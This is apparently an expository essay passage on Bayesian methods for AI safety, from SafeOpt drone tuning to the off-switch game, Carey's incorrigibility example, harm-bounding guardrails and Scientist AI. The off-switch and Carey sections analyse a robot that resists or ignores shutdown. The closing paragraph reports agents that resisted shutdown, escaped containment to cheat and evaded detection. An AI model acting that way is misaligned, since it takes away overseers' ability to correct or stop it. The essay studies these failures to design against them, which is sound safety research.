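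Many variational approximations leave out such connections by treating the variables as independent. If the exact posterior is Gaussian, the best approximation of this kind gives each link a standard deviation of 0.03 kilograms, a tenth of the correct value. An engineer could easily read that number and predict the robot's behaviour from it, because the robot uses the same number, but would have no reason to suspect that it was wrong.

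### Can people correct a transparent model?

The third meaning matters most for safety, and only tests with people can measure it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula that used either two or eight features. Some saw the formula, and others only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone on nearly all the apartments.

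People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing its predictions, so it did well on simulatability. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to see whether people would catch a serious error. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the price by $700,000. In three of the experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The other experiment, in which participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, found no clear difference.

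Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. When they warned some participants in the last experiment that the apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Their analysis of the first two experiments also fits this explanation, since people who saw all eight features and their weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and made the least accurate price estimates of their own. Thousands of clusters are unlikely to help people if eight weights are already too many for them to use well.

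This is only indirect evidence about Bayesian agents, because the model was neither Bayesian nor an agent and the participants were members of the public. Experts may benefit more from a transparent model. The researchers themselves designed the misleading apartment by reading the formula to see where it would fail, which they say would have been harder with a black box.

Using Bayesian methods to warn people about unusual cases may be more promising than using them to build readable models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to detect such cases. The Gaussian process score that Keller and colleagues used does something very similar for a black-box neural policy.

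## SafeOpt: tuning a flying robot without a crash

Zhou and colleagues give Bayesian optimisation their top mark for safety. Bayesian optimisation looks for a machine's best settings in as few trials as possible, using a model of how performance depends on the settings. The ordinary version is not safe, because it tends to try the settings whose performance is most uncertain. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which avoids risky trials and has a mathematical guarantee. Other researchers then used it to tune a drone in flight, although their version did not meet all the conditions of the guarantee.

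### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

SafeOpt assumes that a single number, f(x), measures how well the machine works with settings x, and that x is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The designers have to supply at least one setting that they know is safe. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far, which gives every setting a predicted performance μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x).
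2. Count a setting as safe if μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h, where the multiplier β controls how cautious the algorithm is.
3. Among the safe settings, find those that might perform best and those that might allow the safe set to grow.
4. Try whichever of these has the widest error bar.

Suppose a setting has a predicted performance of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the threshold is 0.3. With a multiplier of 2, the lower bound is 0.4, so SafeOpt counts the setting as safe. With a multiplier of 4, the lower bound is 0.2, so SafeOpt does not try it yet. If trials of similar settings reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 without changing the mean, the lower bound with a multiplier of 4 rises to 0.4, and the setting is added to the safe set. The safe set grows outwards from the starting point in this way.

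The original version also uses a limit L on how steeply performance can change. If a safe setting has a lower bound of ℓ, any setting at distance d from it is also safe as long as ℓ − L × d ≥ h.

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tried the safe setting with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones. SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe region to reach a better safe one. Sui and colleagues therefore compare its results with the best performance an algorithm could reach safely from the starting point, which may be well below the true optimum.

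### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem of Sui and colleagues states that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one within a chosen margin of the best reachable performance. The designer picks δ, the acceptable chance of failure for the whole run. The theorem assumes that:

- the starting settings really are safe
- the designer knows a suitable kernel for f, and a bound B on the function's complexity as measured by that kernel
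- the designer knows a limit on the function's slope
- the measurement noise averages zero and never exceeds a fixed size.

The multiplier must also satisfy

β² = 2B + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ)

where t is the number of the trial and γ_t is the most information that t trials could provide about the function. If γ_t is 1 and δ is 1%, the multiplier is already above 170 on the first trial. In the example above, a multiplier that large would require a standard deviation below 0.002. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, give a version of the theorem with a much smaller multiplier, which also allows for several safety limits and for some kinds of unbounded noise, including Gaussian noise.

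The complexity measure is the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from copies of the kernel. If the kernel's maximum is 1, a single copy of it, a bump of height 1, has a norm of 1. If two settings have a kernel similarity of 0.9, the simplest function that equals +1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of about 4.5. The norm therefore grows when a function is taller or when it changes more sharply between similar settings. An engineer may know how sensitive a machine is to its settings, but that doesn't directly give a value for this norm.

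The guarantee is also less Bayesian than the algorithm. It treats f as fixed and unknown, and its probability is over the measurement noise, so it holds for every function that satisfies the assumptions, however unlikely under the prior. A purely Bayesian version can drop the complexity bound, but only by assuming that f was drawn from the designer's prior. If that prior is wrong, such a guarantee gives little assurance about any one machine, as with the regret bound for posterior sampling.

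### Tuning a drone

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, applied SafeOpt to a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small drone with four rotors. They tuned the two numbers k₁ and k₂ in the rule for its tilt:

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂ẋ

Here u is the desired tilt, x the drone's position, r the target position and ẋ the drone's velocity. The first number controls how strongly the drone corrects its position, and the second damps its movement. In each five-second flight, the drone had to move one metre to a new position. The score penalised position errors, excessive movement and large control inputs. A setting counted as safe if it did not perform much worse than the starting one, which was stable but slow.

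SafeOpt chose from 10,000 combinations of the two numbers. After 30 flights totalling 150 seconds, it had found a setting that moved the drone quickly and smoothly. None of the flights fell below the safety threshold. The researchers point out that ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with a setting that makes the drone unstable.

This is impressive evidence of data efficiency but weaker evidence of safety. If the flights were independent, 30 without a violation would still be compatible with a violation rate of almost 10% per flight. The designers also supplied a working controller with only two numbers left to tune, and they fixed the kernel's settings in advance using their knowledge of the drone.

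The theorem did not cover these flights, because the researchers set the multiplier to 2. They also left out the slope limit, but their 2016 paper proves that SafeOpt remains safe without it if the multiplier is large enough. The paper also explains that the theoretical multiplier may be too cautious for experiments, and that a constant multiplier roughly limits the risk of each trial rather than the risk of the whole run. If the model is right, a setting's true performance has a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations below the prediction. If the predictions for all 30 flights had been exactly two standard deviations above the safety threshold, and their errors were independent, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50%. The actual risk was presumably much lower, because many of the settings were well above the threshold.

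The drone did have a serious crash in a later experiment, reported in the 2016 paper. The researchers were tuning a more sophisticated controller and at first defined safety only by how closely the drone followed its target. SafeOpt moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, which tracked the target well but amplified measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after the crash. They then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on the drone's rotation. With both limits, SafeOpt stopped expanding its set of safe settings before it reached the dangerous ones.

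They also had the drone fly in a circle, and used what it had learned at 1 metre per second to choose settings for higher speeds. It reached 1.8 metres per second without breaking its limits. As the crash showed, SafeOpt can protect only against dangers the designer has written into a limit. Similarly, an agent with the wrong goal can do harm by pursuing it well.

### When the multiplier is only a guess

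Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that the drone experiments were typical. As far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the theorem's multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4, which voids the guarantee. Designers also can't find a good constant by trial and error, because the multiplier is supposed to make those trials safe.

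To see whether this matters, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and fitted Gaussian processes to noisy samples from them. With a multiplier of 2, the true function left the error band somewhere in 27% of cases on average. The samples covered only a quarter of the range, so the model often had to extrapolate, but SafeOpt also has to extrapolate whenever it expands the safe set.

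They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. One version used a constant multiplier of 2. The others used a modern formula that gives a much smaller multiplier than the original theorem, with a 1% limit on the chance of failure and different values for the complexity bound:

| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
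|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Bound of 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Bound of 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Bound of 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

Final performance is measured on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's true maximum (100%).

The version with a bound of 2.5 meets the 1% limit on average, but the theorem guarantees that limit for every function, and on the worst one the failure rate was 13 times the limit. With the correct bound, there were no violations, but nearly a third of the runs never got started. Doubling the bound as a precaution would have left more than two-thirds of the runs stuck. The modern formula adds the complexity bound to the multiplier, so a bound of 10 requires a multiplier of more than 10.

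SafeOpt also tried unsafe settings when the kernel's length scale was four times too long, which made the model smoother than the real function.

These tests all used artificial functions, so the failure rates don't apply to drones. But they show that the constant used on the drone can fail badly even when the kernel is exactly right. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that SafeOpt, as used in practice, is cautious but does not provide hard safety. This caution is still useful when a few failures are acceptable, but it doesn't justify a rating of "excellent".

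### Safety from a slope limit

Their proposed repair is LoSBO (Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization), which takes the Gaussian process out of the safety rule. The designer supplies a limit L on the function's slope and a limit E on the size of the noise. After measuring a performance of y at one setting, LoSBO adds every setting within a distance d that satisfies

y − E − L × d ≥ h

If the measured performance is 0.6, the noise is at most 0.05, the slope is at most 2 and the safety threshold is 0.3, then every setting within 0.125 of the measured one is safe. The true performance at the measured setting is at least 0.55, and it can't fall by more than 0.25 over that distance. If the limits on noise and slope are right, the guarantee always holds, not just with high probability.

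LoSBO still uses a Gaussian process to decide which safe setting to try next. A bad kernel or a small multiplier may slow the search, but can't make it unsafe. In the test with 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, reached a final performance of 90.9%, and failed to start in about 0.02% of runs. It outperformed SafeOpt even when SafeOpt had the correct kernel and complexity bound.

LoSBO helps separate the effects of Bayesian inference from those of built-in knowledge. Its safety comes entirely from the two limits supplied by the designer, and Bayesian inference only helps to find good settings quickly. An algorithm without a Bayesian model could use the same safety rule.

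The test favoured LoSBO, though, because the researchers calculated each function's steepest slope from the function itself and added 10%, which nobody could do with a real drone. They argue that engineers can often get a slope limit from physics or a detailed simulation, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that the limit is about as hard to estimate as the complexity bound. Berkenkamp and colleagues had dropped the slope limit from the drone experiments partly because they found a kernel easier to specify. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore properly, and its creators suspect that it could get stuck on some unusual functions, though they did not see this happen.

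### Unknown bounds and many settings

Another approach is to learn the complexity bound from data. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates the bound as trials come in, and warns that a high estimate makes the search too cautious while a low one can make it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* goes further by proving that an algorithm using such an estimate is safe. At the start, any such method needs data to estimate the bound but needs the bound to collect data safely. Fiedler and colleagues raise this objection to estimating the slope limit, and it applies here too.

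In January 2025, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe wrote in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that nobody could yet derive a reliable complexity bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. They were applying their own methods at the time to a controller that keeps a car on its intended path.

SafeOpt is also hard to use on machines with many settings, because it checks each point on a grid. The drone's 10,000 combinations correspond to 100 values for each of two settings. Six settings would require 100⁶, or a trillion, combinations. Fiedler and colleagues say such algorithms become impractical above about three settings. Kirschner and colleagues got around this when tuning a particle accelerator by searching along one line at a time through the space of possible settings.

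LoS-GP-UCB, a variant of LoSBO, needs no grid. Its safe set is a collection of overlapping balls, one around each measured setting, and a standard optimiser can search inside each ball separately. It was tested on artificial functions with two, six and ten dimensions, using 100 trials per run. It reportedly achieved excellent performance while staying safe, but was compared only with random search.

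Ten parameters may be enough for many hand-designed controllers, but they are far too few for most neural policies. Even PILCO's small network had 305. Tuning a few parameters in a controller that already works is much easier than learning a policy from scratch, so SafeOpt's record can't be compared directly with that of neural reinforcement learning.

### How neural policies stay within limits

Constrained policy learning is the closest neural counterpart to SafeOpt. It trains a network to solve a constrained Markov decision process, which sets a ceiling on expected violations. A common method subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and raises the penalty whenever expected violations exceed the ceiling. A network that starts with no knowledge of the danger therefore has to commit violations, at least in simulation, to learn to avoid them.

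Berkenkamp and colleagues note that guarantees for this kind of policy search hold only in expectation. Suppose a drone may crash in 1% of flights on average. Over 30 independent flights, the chance of at least one crash is 26%. SafeOpt's theorem gives a much stronger guarantee. With δ = 1%, it would limit the chance of any violation in the whole run to 1%, if its assumptions held. The drone experiments used a constant multiplier, so they did not have that guarantee either.

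A safety filter can protect a machine without retraining the network. When the network outputs an action, the filter uses a model of the machine to check whether the machine could still avoid danger after taking it. If not, the filter substitutes a safe action, usually the one closest to the network's. The software that rejects AMP1's excessively fast or unreachable movements is a simple safety filter.

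For example, a robot moving at 1 metre per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs half a metre to stop. The filter lets the network steer freely until the robot is half a metre from a wall, and then brakes. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the robot needs a metre to stop and hits the wall. Berkenkamp and colleagues also say that methods for keeping a system inside a safe region need a model accurate enough to guarantee safety. SafeOpt doesn't need a model of the drone's motion, but it does need a model of how performance depends on the settings.

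A filter can also use a Bayesian model, leaving a wider safety margin where the model is uncertain. Kamthe and Deisenroth's planner kept its cart away from the wall in much the same way. The network can then remain a black box while the Bayesian model limits its actions.

Neural networks can also learn what is dangerous before they control a real machine. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) introduced CARL, which builds on the PETS ensemble. CARL first practises in varied environments, such as simulations, where accidents do no harm. It then plans more cautiously in a new environment and keeps updating its model as it gains experience.

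One version of CARL scores each plan by the average of the worst half of its predicted outcomes. Suppose four predictions give a risky plan rewards of 12, 10, 8 and −6, while a safe plan always earns 5. The risky plan has the higher overall average, at 6, but its two worst outcomes average only 1, so CARL picks the safe plan. Another version predicts the probability of a catastrophe directly and subtracts a penalty for it from the plan's score, which is useful when a dangerous shortcut would earn a high reward.

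Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on simulated machines that differed from those in training, including a wider car, a cart with a longer pole, a half-cheetah with a different disabled joint, and a robotic hand with larger balls. Within a few episodes, it earned more reward and had fewer catastrophic failures than the other learning methods they tried. But CARL has no safety guarantee, because its caution depends on whether its ensemble detects an unfamiliar danger, much as SafeOpt's depends on whether its error bars are wide enough.

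## The off-switch game and Bayesian bounds on harm

SafeOpt could protect the drone only from dangers that its designers had specified as limits. For a household robot or a general-purpose AI agent, nobody can specify every limit in advance. Researchers have proposed two ways for the agent's own uncertainty to fill part of this gap. In the first, the agent is unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off. In the second, it is unsure how the world works, and it rejects any action that a plausible hypothesis predicts will do harm.

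### The off-switch game

An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering an action whose value to the human is U, and it moves first. It has three options:

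- act at once without giving the human a say, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to throw out a box of old papers. With probability 0.6 they are clutter, and throwing them out is worth +10. With probability 0.4 they are the family's records, and throwing them out is worth −12. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A human who knows what is in the box will let the robot throw out clutter but not records, so deferring to the human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

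Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational, informed human is never worse than the alternatives. Its advantage over the next best option is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

In the example, the two terms are 6 and 4.8, so the advantage is 4.8. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence about U. If the robot assumed that the human allowed the action at random half the time, regardless of its value, deferring would be worth only 0.6, and the robot would do better to act at once. An agent that treats its reward function as certain also has no incentive to defer, because it learns nothing from a human who reaches for the switch.

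People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

This falls below 1.2 when e exceeds about 0.44. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. With β = 5, the human would wrongly keep the clutter 12% of the time and wrongly lose the records 8% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 4.9.

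*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that this error formula and the accompanying bell-shaped beliefs are usually unrealistic. It solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on just five statistics.

### When the robot becomes confident

The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot learns. The table keeps the values of +10 and −12 but changes the robot's probability that the papers are clutter:

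| Probability of clutter | Act at once | Defer to a perfect human | Human error rate above which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 9 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 9.78 | 9.9 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 9.978 | 9.99 | 0.12% |

A robot that is 99% sure will therefore ignore anyone who makes mistakes more than about one time in 80. Once the robot has learned all it can from people, it no longer has a reason to let them correct it. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the website Arbital that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites.

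Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that it is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off, because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

The reply works if the robot's confidence is justified. Suppose the human errs 5% of the time and the robot is 99% sure. If 99% is accurate, acting at once gains about 0.4 compared with deferring. If the true probability is still 60%, acting at once loses about 4.3. The theorem doesn't help people whose robot is confident and wrong, though they would need the off switch most.

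Learning may also stall before the robot becomes certain. If someone takes eggs out of the fridge, the robot can't tell whether the goal is an omelette or a cake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when every action that is best for the true goal is also best for another goal, seeing one of those actions can't make the robot certain of the true goal, even if the human never makes a mistake. The remaining uncertainty gives the robot some reason to defer, but the robot may also keep working towards the wrong goal.

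### Inverse reward design

The off-switch game assumes that the robot starts out uncertain. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, show how a robot could derive suitable uncertainty from the reward function its designers wrote. Designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the robot should treat it as evidence about what they want in those situations. The paper models the probability that a designer writes the reward w̃ when the true reward is w* as

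P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × w* · φ̃)

M is the environment the designer had in mind. The vector φ̃ summarises how a robot following the stated reward would behave there, for example, how many steps it would take on grass, and w* scores that behaviour. β now measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. A stated reward is therefore likely if it leads to behaviour that is truly good in M. Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior over true rewards.

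The test environment, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot has to reach a target. The designer expects only dirt and grass and writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages walking on grass. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava. Since there was no lava in M, every possible reward for lava explains the designer's choice equally well, so the posterior for lava is the same as the prior. The posterior also matched the prior for the weights on dead pixels in Bayesian neural networks, which led to errors, but in Lavaland the robot can use the match to tell where not to trust the stated reward.

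The robot also has to account for this uncertainty when it plans. Suppose the target is worth 10, each step costs 1, and the robot considers lava rewards of −10, 0 and +10 equally likely. A five-step route crosses one square of lava, and a nine-step route avoids it. The short route is worth 5 on average and the long one 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short route across the lava. In the worst case, the short route is worth −5 and the long one is still worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case among rewards sampled from the posterior.

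Robots that planned this way entered lava much less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. They still avoided lava when they received 50 raw sensor readings instead of terrain labels. Both kinds of robot did worse when the stated reward depended on a terrain classifier. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robots, and working from its labels made it harder for the other robots to infer how uncertain the reward was.

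The literal robot was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show how much Bayesian inference contributed. A robot with a simple penalty for any terrain missing from the training map might have avoided the lava too. The results also depended on design choices such as the reference point for the worst case, where the average behaviour in the training environment worked best in preliminary tests.

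Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises, such as an unexpected pot of gold, and suggest that it ask its designer instead. Their method also requires the prior to include something close to the true reward. If the robot could describe terrain only by its colour values, for example, there might be no simple formula that rewarded the right squares. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit the further assumption that the robot knows every reward the designer was choosing from.

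### Carey's objection

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when these assumptions fail. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the framework behind the off-switch game, and an incorrigible agent resists correction. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50.

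There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky option at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so although the robot is still uncertain about θ, nothing the human could tell it about θ would change its decision. It takes the risky option and ignores an order to shut down. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases. Those cases lower the game's average value by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, while the best possible outcome is worth only 2, so no human strategy can make the game worth playing.

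Carey notes that a wrong prior has the same effect. If the household robot's prior left out the possibility that the box contains family records, the robot would calculate no benefit from asking. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply in these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about U are correct.

Carey considers several repairs. A robot hard-coded to shut down on command makes the game worth 0.9 to the human, but only if it must pass through a state in which the human can give the command. If there is a way around that state, the faulty robot takes it. Designers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then a robot that works properly shuts down too. Setting the reward to exactly what the robot expects to receive by continuing should leave it indifferent, but its behaviour then depends on whether avoiding the switch slightly increases or reduces its reward.

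Another proposal, by Milli and colleagues, is for the robot to follow orders for a while and then check how well its model predicts them. This can catch some errors in the model, but Carey argues that a robot protected against only some kinds of error will still resist correction when it has another kind.

Defenders of the off-switch game can reply that designers should give the robot a very broad prior. Carey answers that such a prior would have to cover everything that could possibly matter, and that nobody can do the required computation. He prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code. His position is more convincing for a robot that can't get around the switch, because people need the switch most when the rest of the design has failed. For a robot that can get around it, neither side has a full solution.

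### An agent that plans for the worst

The second line of theory is about uncertainty over how the world works. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised Bayesian agent that assumes the worst within reason. It ranks its world models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of the total. It then chooses the policy

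π = argmax_π min_ν V(π, ν)

where V(π, ν) is the expected reward of policy π in world ν, and the minimum is over the world models it has kept.

Suppose three world models have posterior probabilities of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03. They predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0 for a new action, and all three predict 0.6 for a familiar one. With β = 0.95, the agent keeps the first two models. The worst prediction for the new action is 0.8, so the agent takes the new action. With β = 0.98, it keeps all three models, and the worst prediction for the new action is 0, so it takes the familiar one.

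An agent like this would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a human. At each step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every option has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking for help falls towards zero.

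Their safety theorem covers any event E that has never happened before, as long as a computer could check for it within certain limits of time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E × w)

Here w is the prior probability of the true world, and c_E relates it to the prior probability of a world that is identical until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. Until E happens, the data can't rule out the second world, so an agent that is pessimistic enough takes it into account and avoids E. This protects people, although Leike and Hutter used a world of the same kind to build the dogmatic prior that trapped AIXI in a bad policy.

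The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, which is a major advantage over SafeOpt's written limits. But the required pessimism can be extreme. If w is 1 in 1,000 and c_E is 1 in 100, β must be at least 99.99999% to limit the risk to 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest that the agent first watch the mentor for a long time, which should raise the probability of the true world.

The theorem applies equally to disasters and to welcome firsts, such as a new cure. It gives no protection against a disaster that the mentor causes. It also assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that they have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent.

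### Bounding the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate system that checks each action another agent proposes. They compare the guardrail to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. The average of the members' risk estimates could be too low, because the correct member may be in the minority. The highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct one, but it may come from a member with an absurd theory. The guardrail should therefore use the highest estimate from a member whose theory is still plausible.

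For example, suppose three hypotheses about a proposed action remain:

| Hypothesis | Posterior probability | Predicted chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.018 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.009 |

The average risk, which is the sum of the products, is 3.6%. Bengio and colleagues' first method picks the hypothesis with the largest product, which is B, and reports B's risk, 20%. They prove that with enough data, the true risk is no higher than the figure this method reports. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, which is unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next. It also gives no figure for how much data is enough.

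Their second method drops the assumption of independence. It keeps each hypothesis whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones, and reports the highest risk among those it keeps. With α = 0.05, it keeps A and B and reports 20%. With α = 0.005, it also keeps C and reports 90%. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the reported risk is never below the true risk, at any time or for any action.

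Both results require the true hypothesis to have a prior probability above zero. If the prior excludes it, the posterior may settle on the closest available hypothesis, whose estimate of the risk could be far too low. The requirement is strong because the true hypothesis has to describe everything relevant to the data and to the harm. Bengio and colleagues list finding bounds that need only partial explanations as an open problem.

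The guardrails were tested on a simulated agent that chose among ten actions up to 25 times. Each action's average reward depended on ten hidden yes-or-no values, which gave 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. A reward above a set threshold caused an explosion and ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety.

With α close to 0, the second guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it allowed most actions, and the agent died often. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk. A 95% guarantee in this test would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is in the over-cautious range. The more useful settings therefore had no meaningful guarantee, as with the constant multiplier in SafeOpt. The test also made the guardrails' task easier by including the truth among the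 hypotheses.

A limit on the risk of each action may still allow a high total risk. Even with a guardrail that used the true risks, the agent died often when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of an explosion. If each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion is 93%.

The cautious method has an advantage that the test didn't measure. Harm and recorded harm look the same in the data until someone tampers with the records. An average over hypotheses might give little weight to the hypothesis that counts unrecorded harm. With a small enough α, the cautious set very probably keeps both hypotheses until the first attempt at tampering, so the guardrail can reject the tampering.

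### Scientist AI and LawZero

Bengio's larger project is Scientist AI, a system that would predict the consequences of actions without having goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) presented it in February as a safer alternative to AI agents. In June, Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal to develop Scientist AI, with $40 million from philanthropists. In August, LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation.

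*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the design. A neural network learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior for statements in ordinary language. The training data distinguish facts from claims. If someone writes on a web page that a drug is safe, for example, the data record as fact only that they wrote it, and the network has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. This is meant to stop the network from just repeating what people say. A guardrail then blocks any answer or action that is predicted to increase risk too much.

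During training, the network never receives a reward for what its predictions cause. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes it unlikely to learn to manipulate people. To cause serious harm, it would have to underestimate the risk in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few of the possible networks would do that. Their theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

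R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training losses, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the theorem would limit the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor to one in a million. The paper argues that both numbers should be small but gives no measured value for either, and nobody has yet measured them in a real system.

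This argument relies less on uncertainty than the earlier ones. Designers choose not to reward the predictor for consequences during training, and they could make the same choice for a non-Bayesian predictor. The Bayesian posterior matters because it defines what an honest answer is. If the posterior assigns too little probability to a danger, the theorem doesn't help. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

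The paper specifies what converting text into facts and claims has to achieve, but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine article from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems. By late 2026, the programme had therefore produced theorems, a detailed design and small experiments, but had not yet demonstrated a working product.

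### What training on human feedback offers

The AI systems that people use today instead learn what people want through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and training then favours outputs that this network scores highly. Like inverse reward design, the method treats human judgements as evidence about a goal that nobody can write down. But the standard version keeps only a single best guess of that goal, so there is no posterior for working out when the model should defer to people.

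The great advantage of black-box training is that it works on very large networks. Designers can train a model directly to accept correction or refuse dangerous requests, without writing a prior over everything people might value, and then test how often it does so. A good test result gives no guarantee about situations outside the test, though the theorems in this section give none either if their assumptions fail.

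Bengio and colleagues criticise human feedback for rewarding outputs according to their effect on the people who judge them. This can teach a model to say what people like to hear, and they argue that it also encourages hidden goals. They cite experiments in which AI systems resisted shutdown. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and tried to avoid detection. These incidents show that current training methods don't prevent serious misbehaviour, but they don't show that a Bayesian agent of similar ability would have behaved better.

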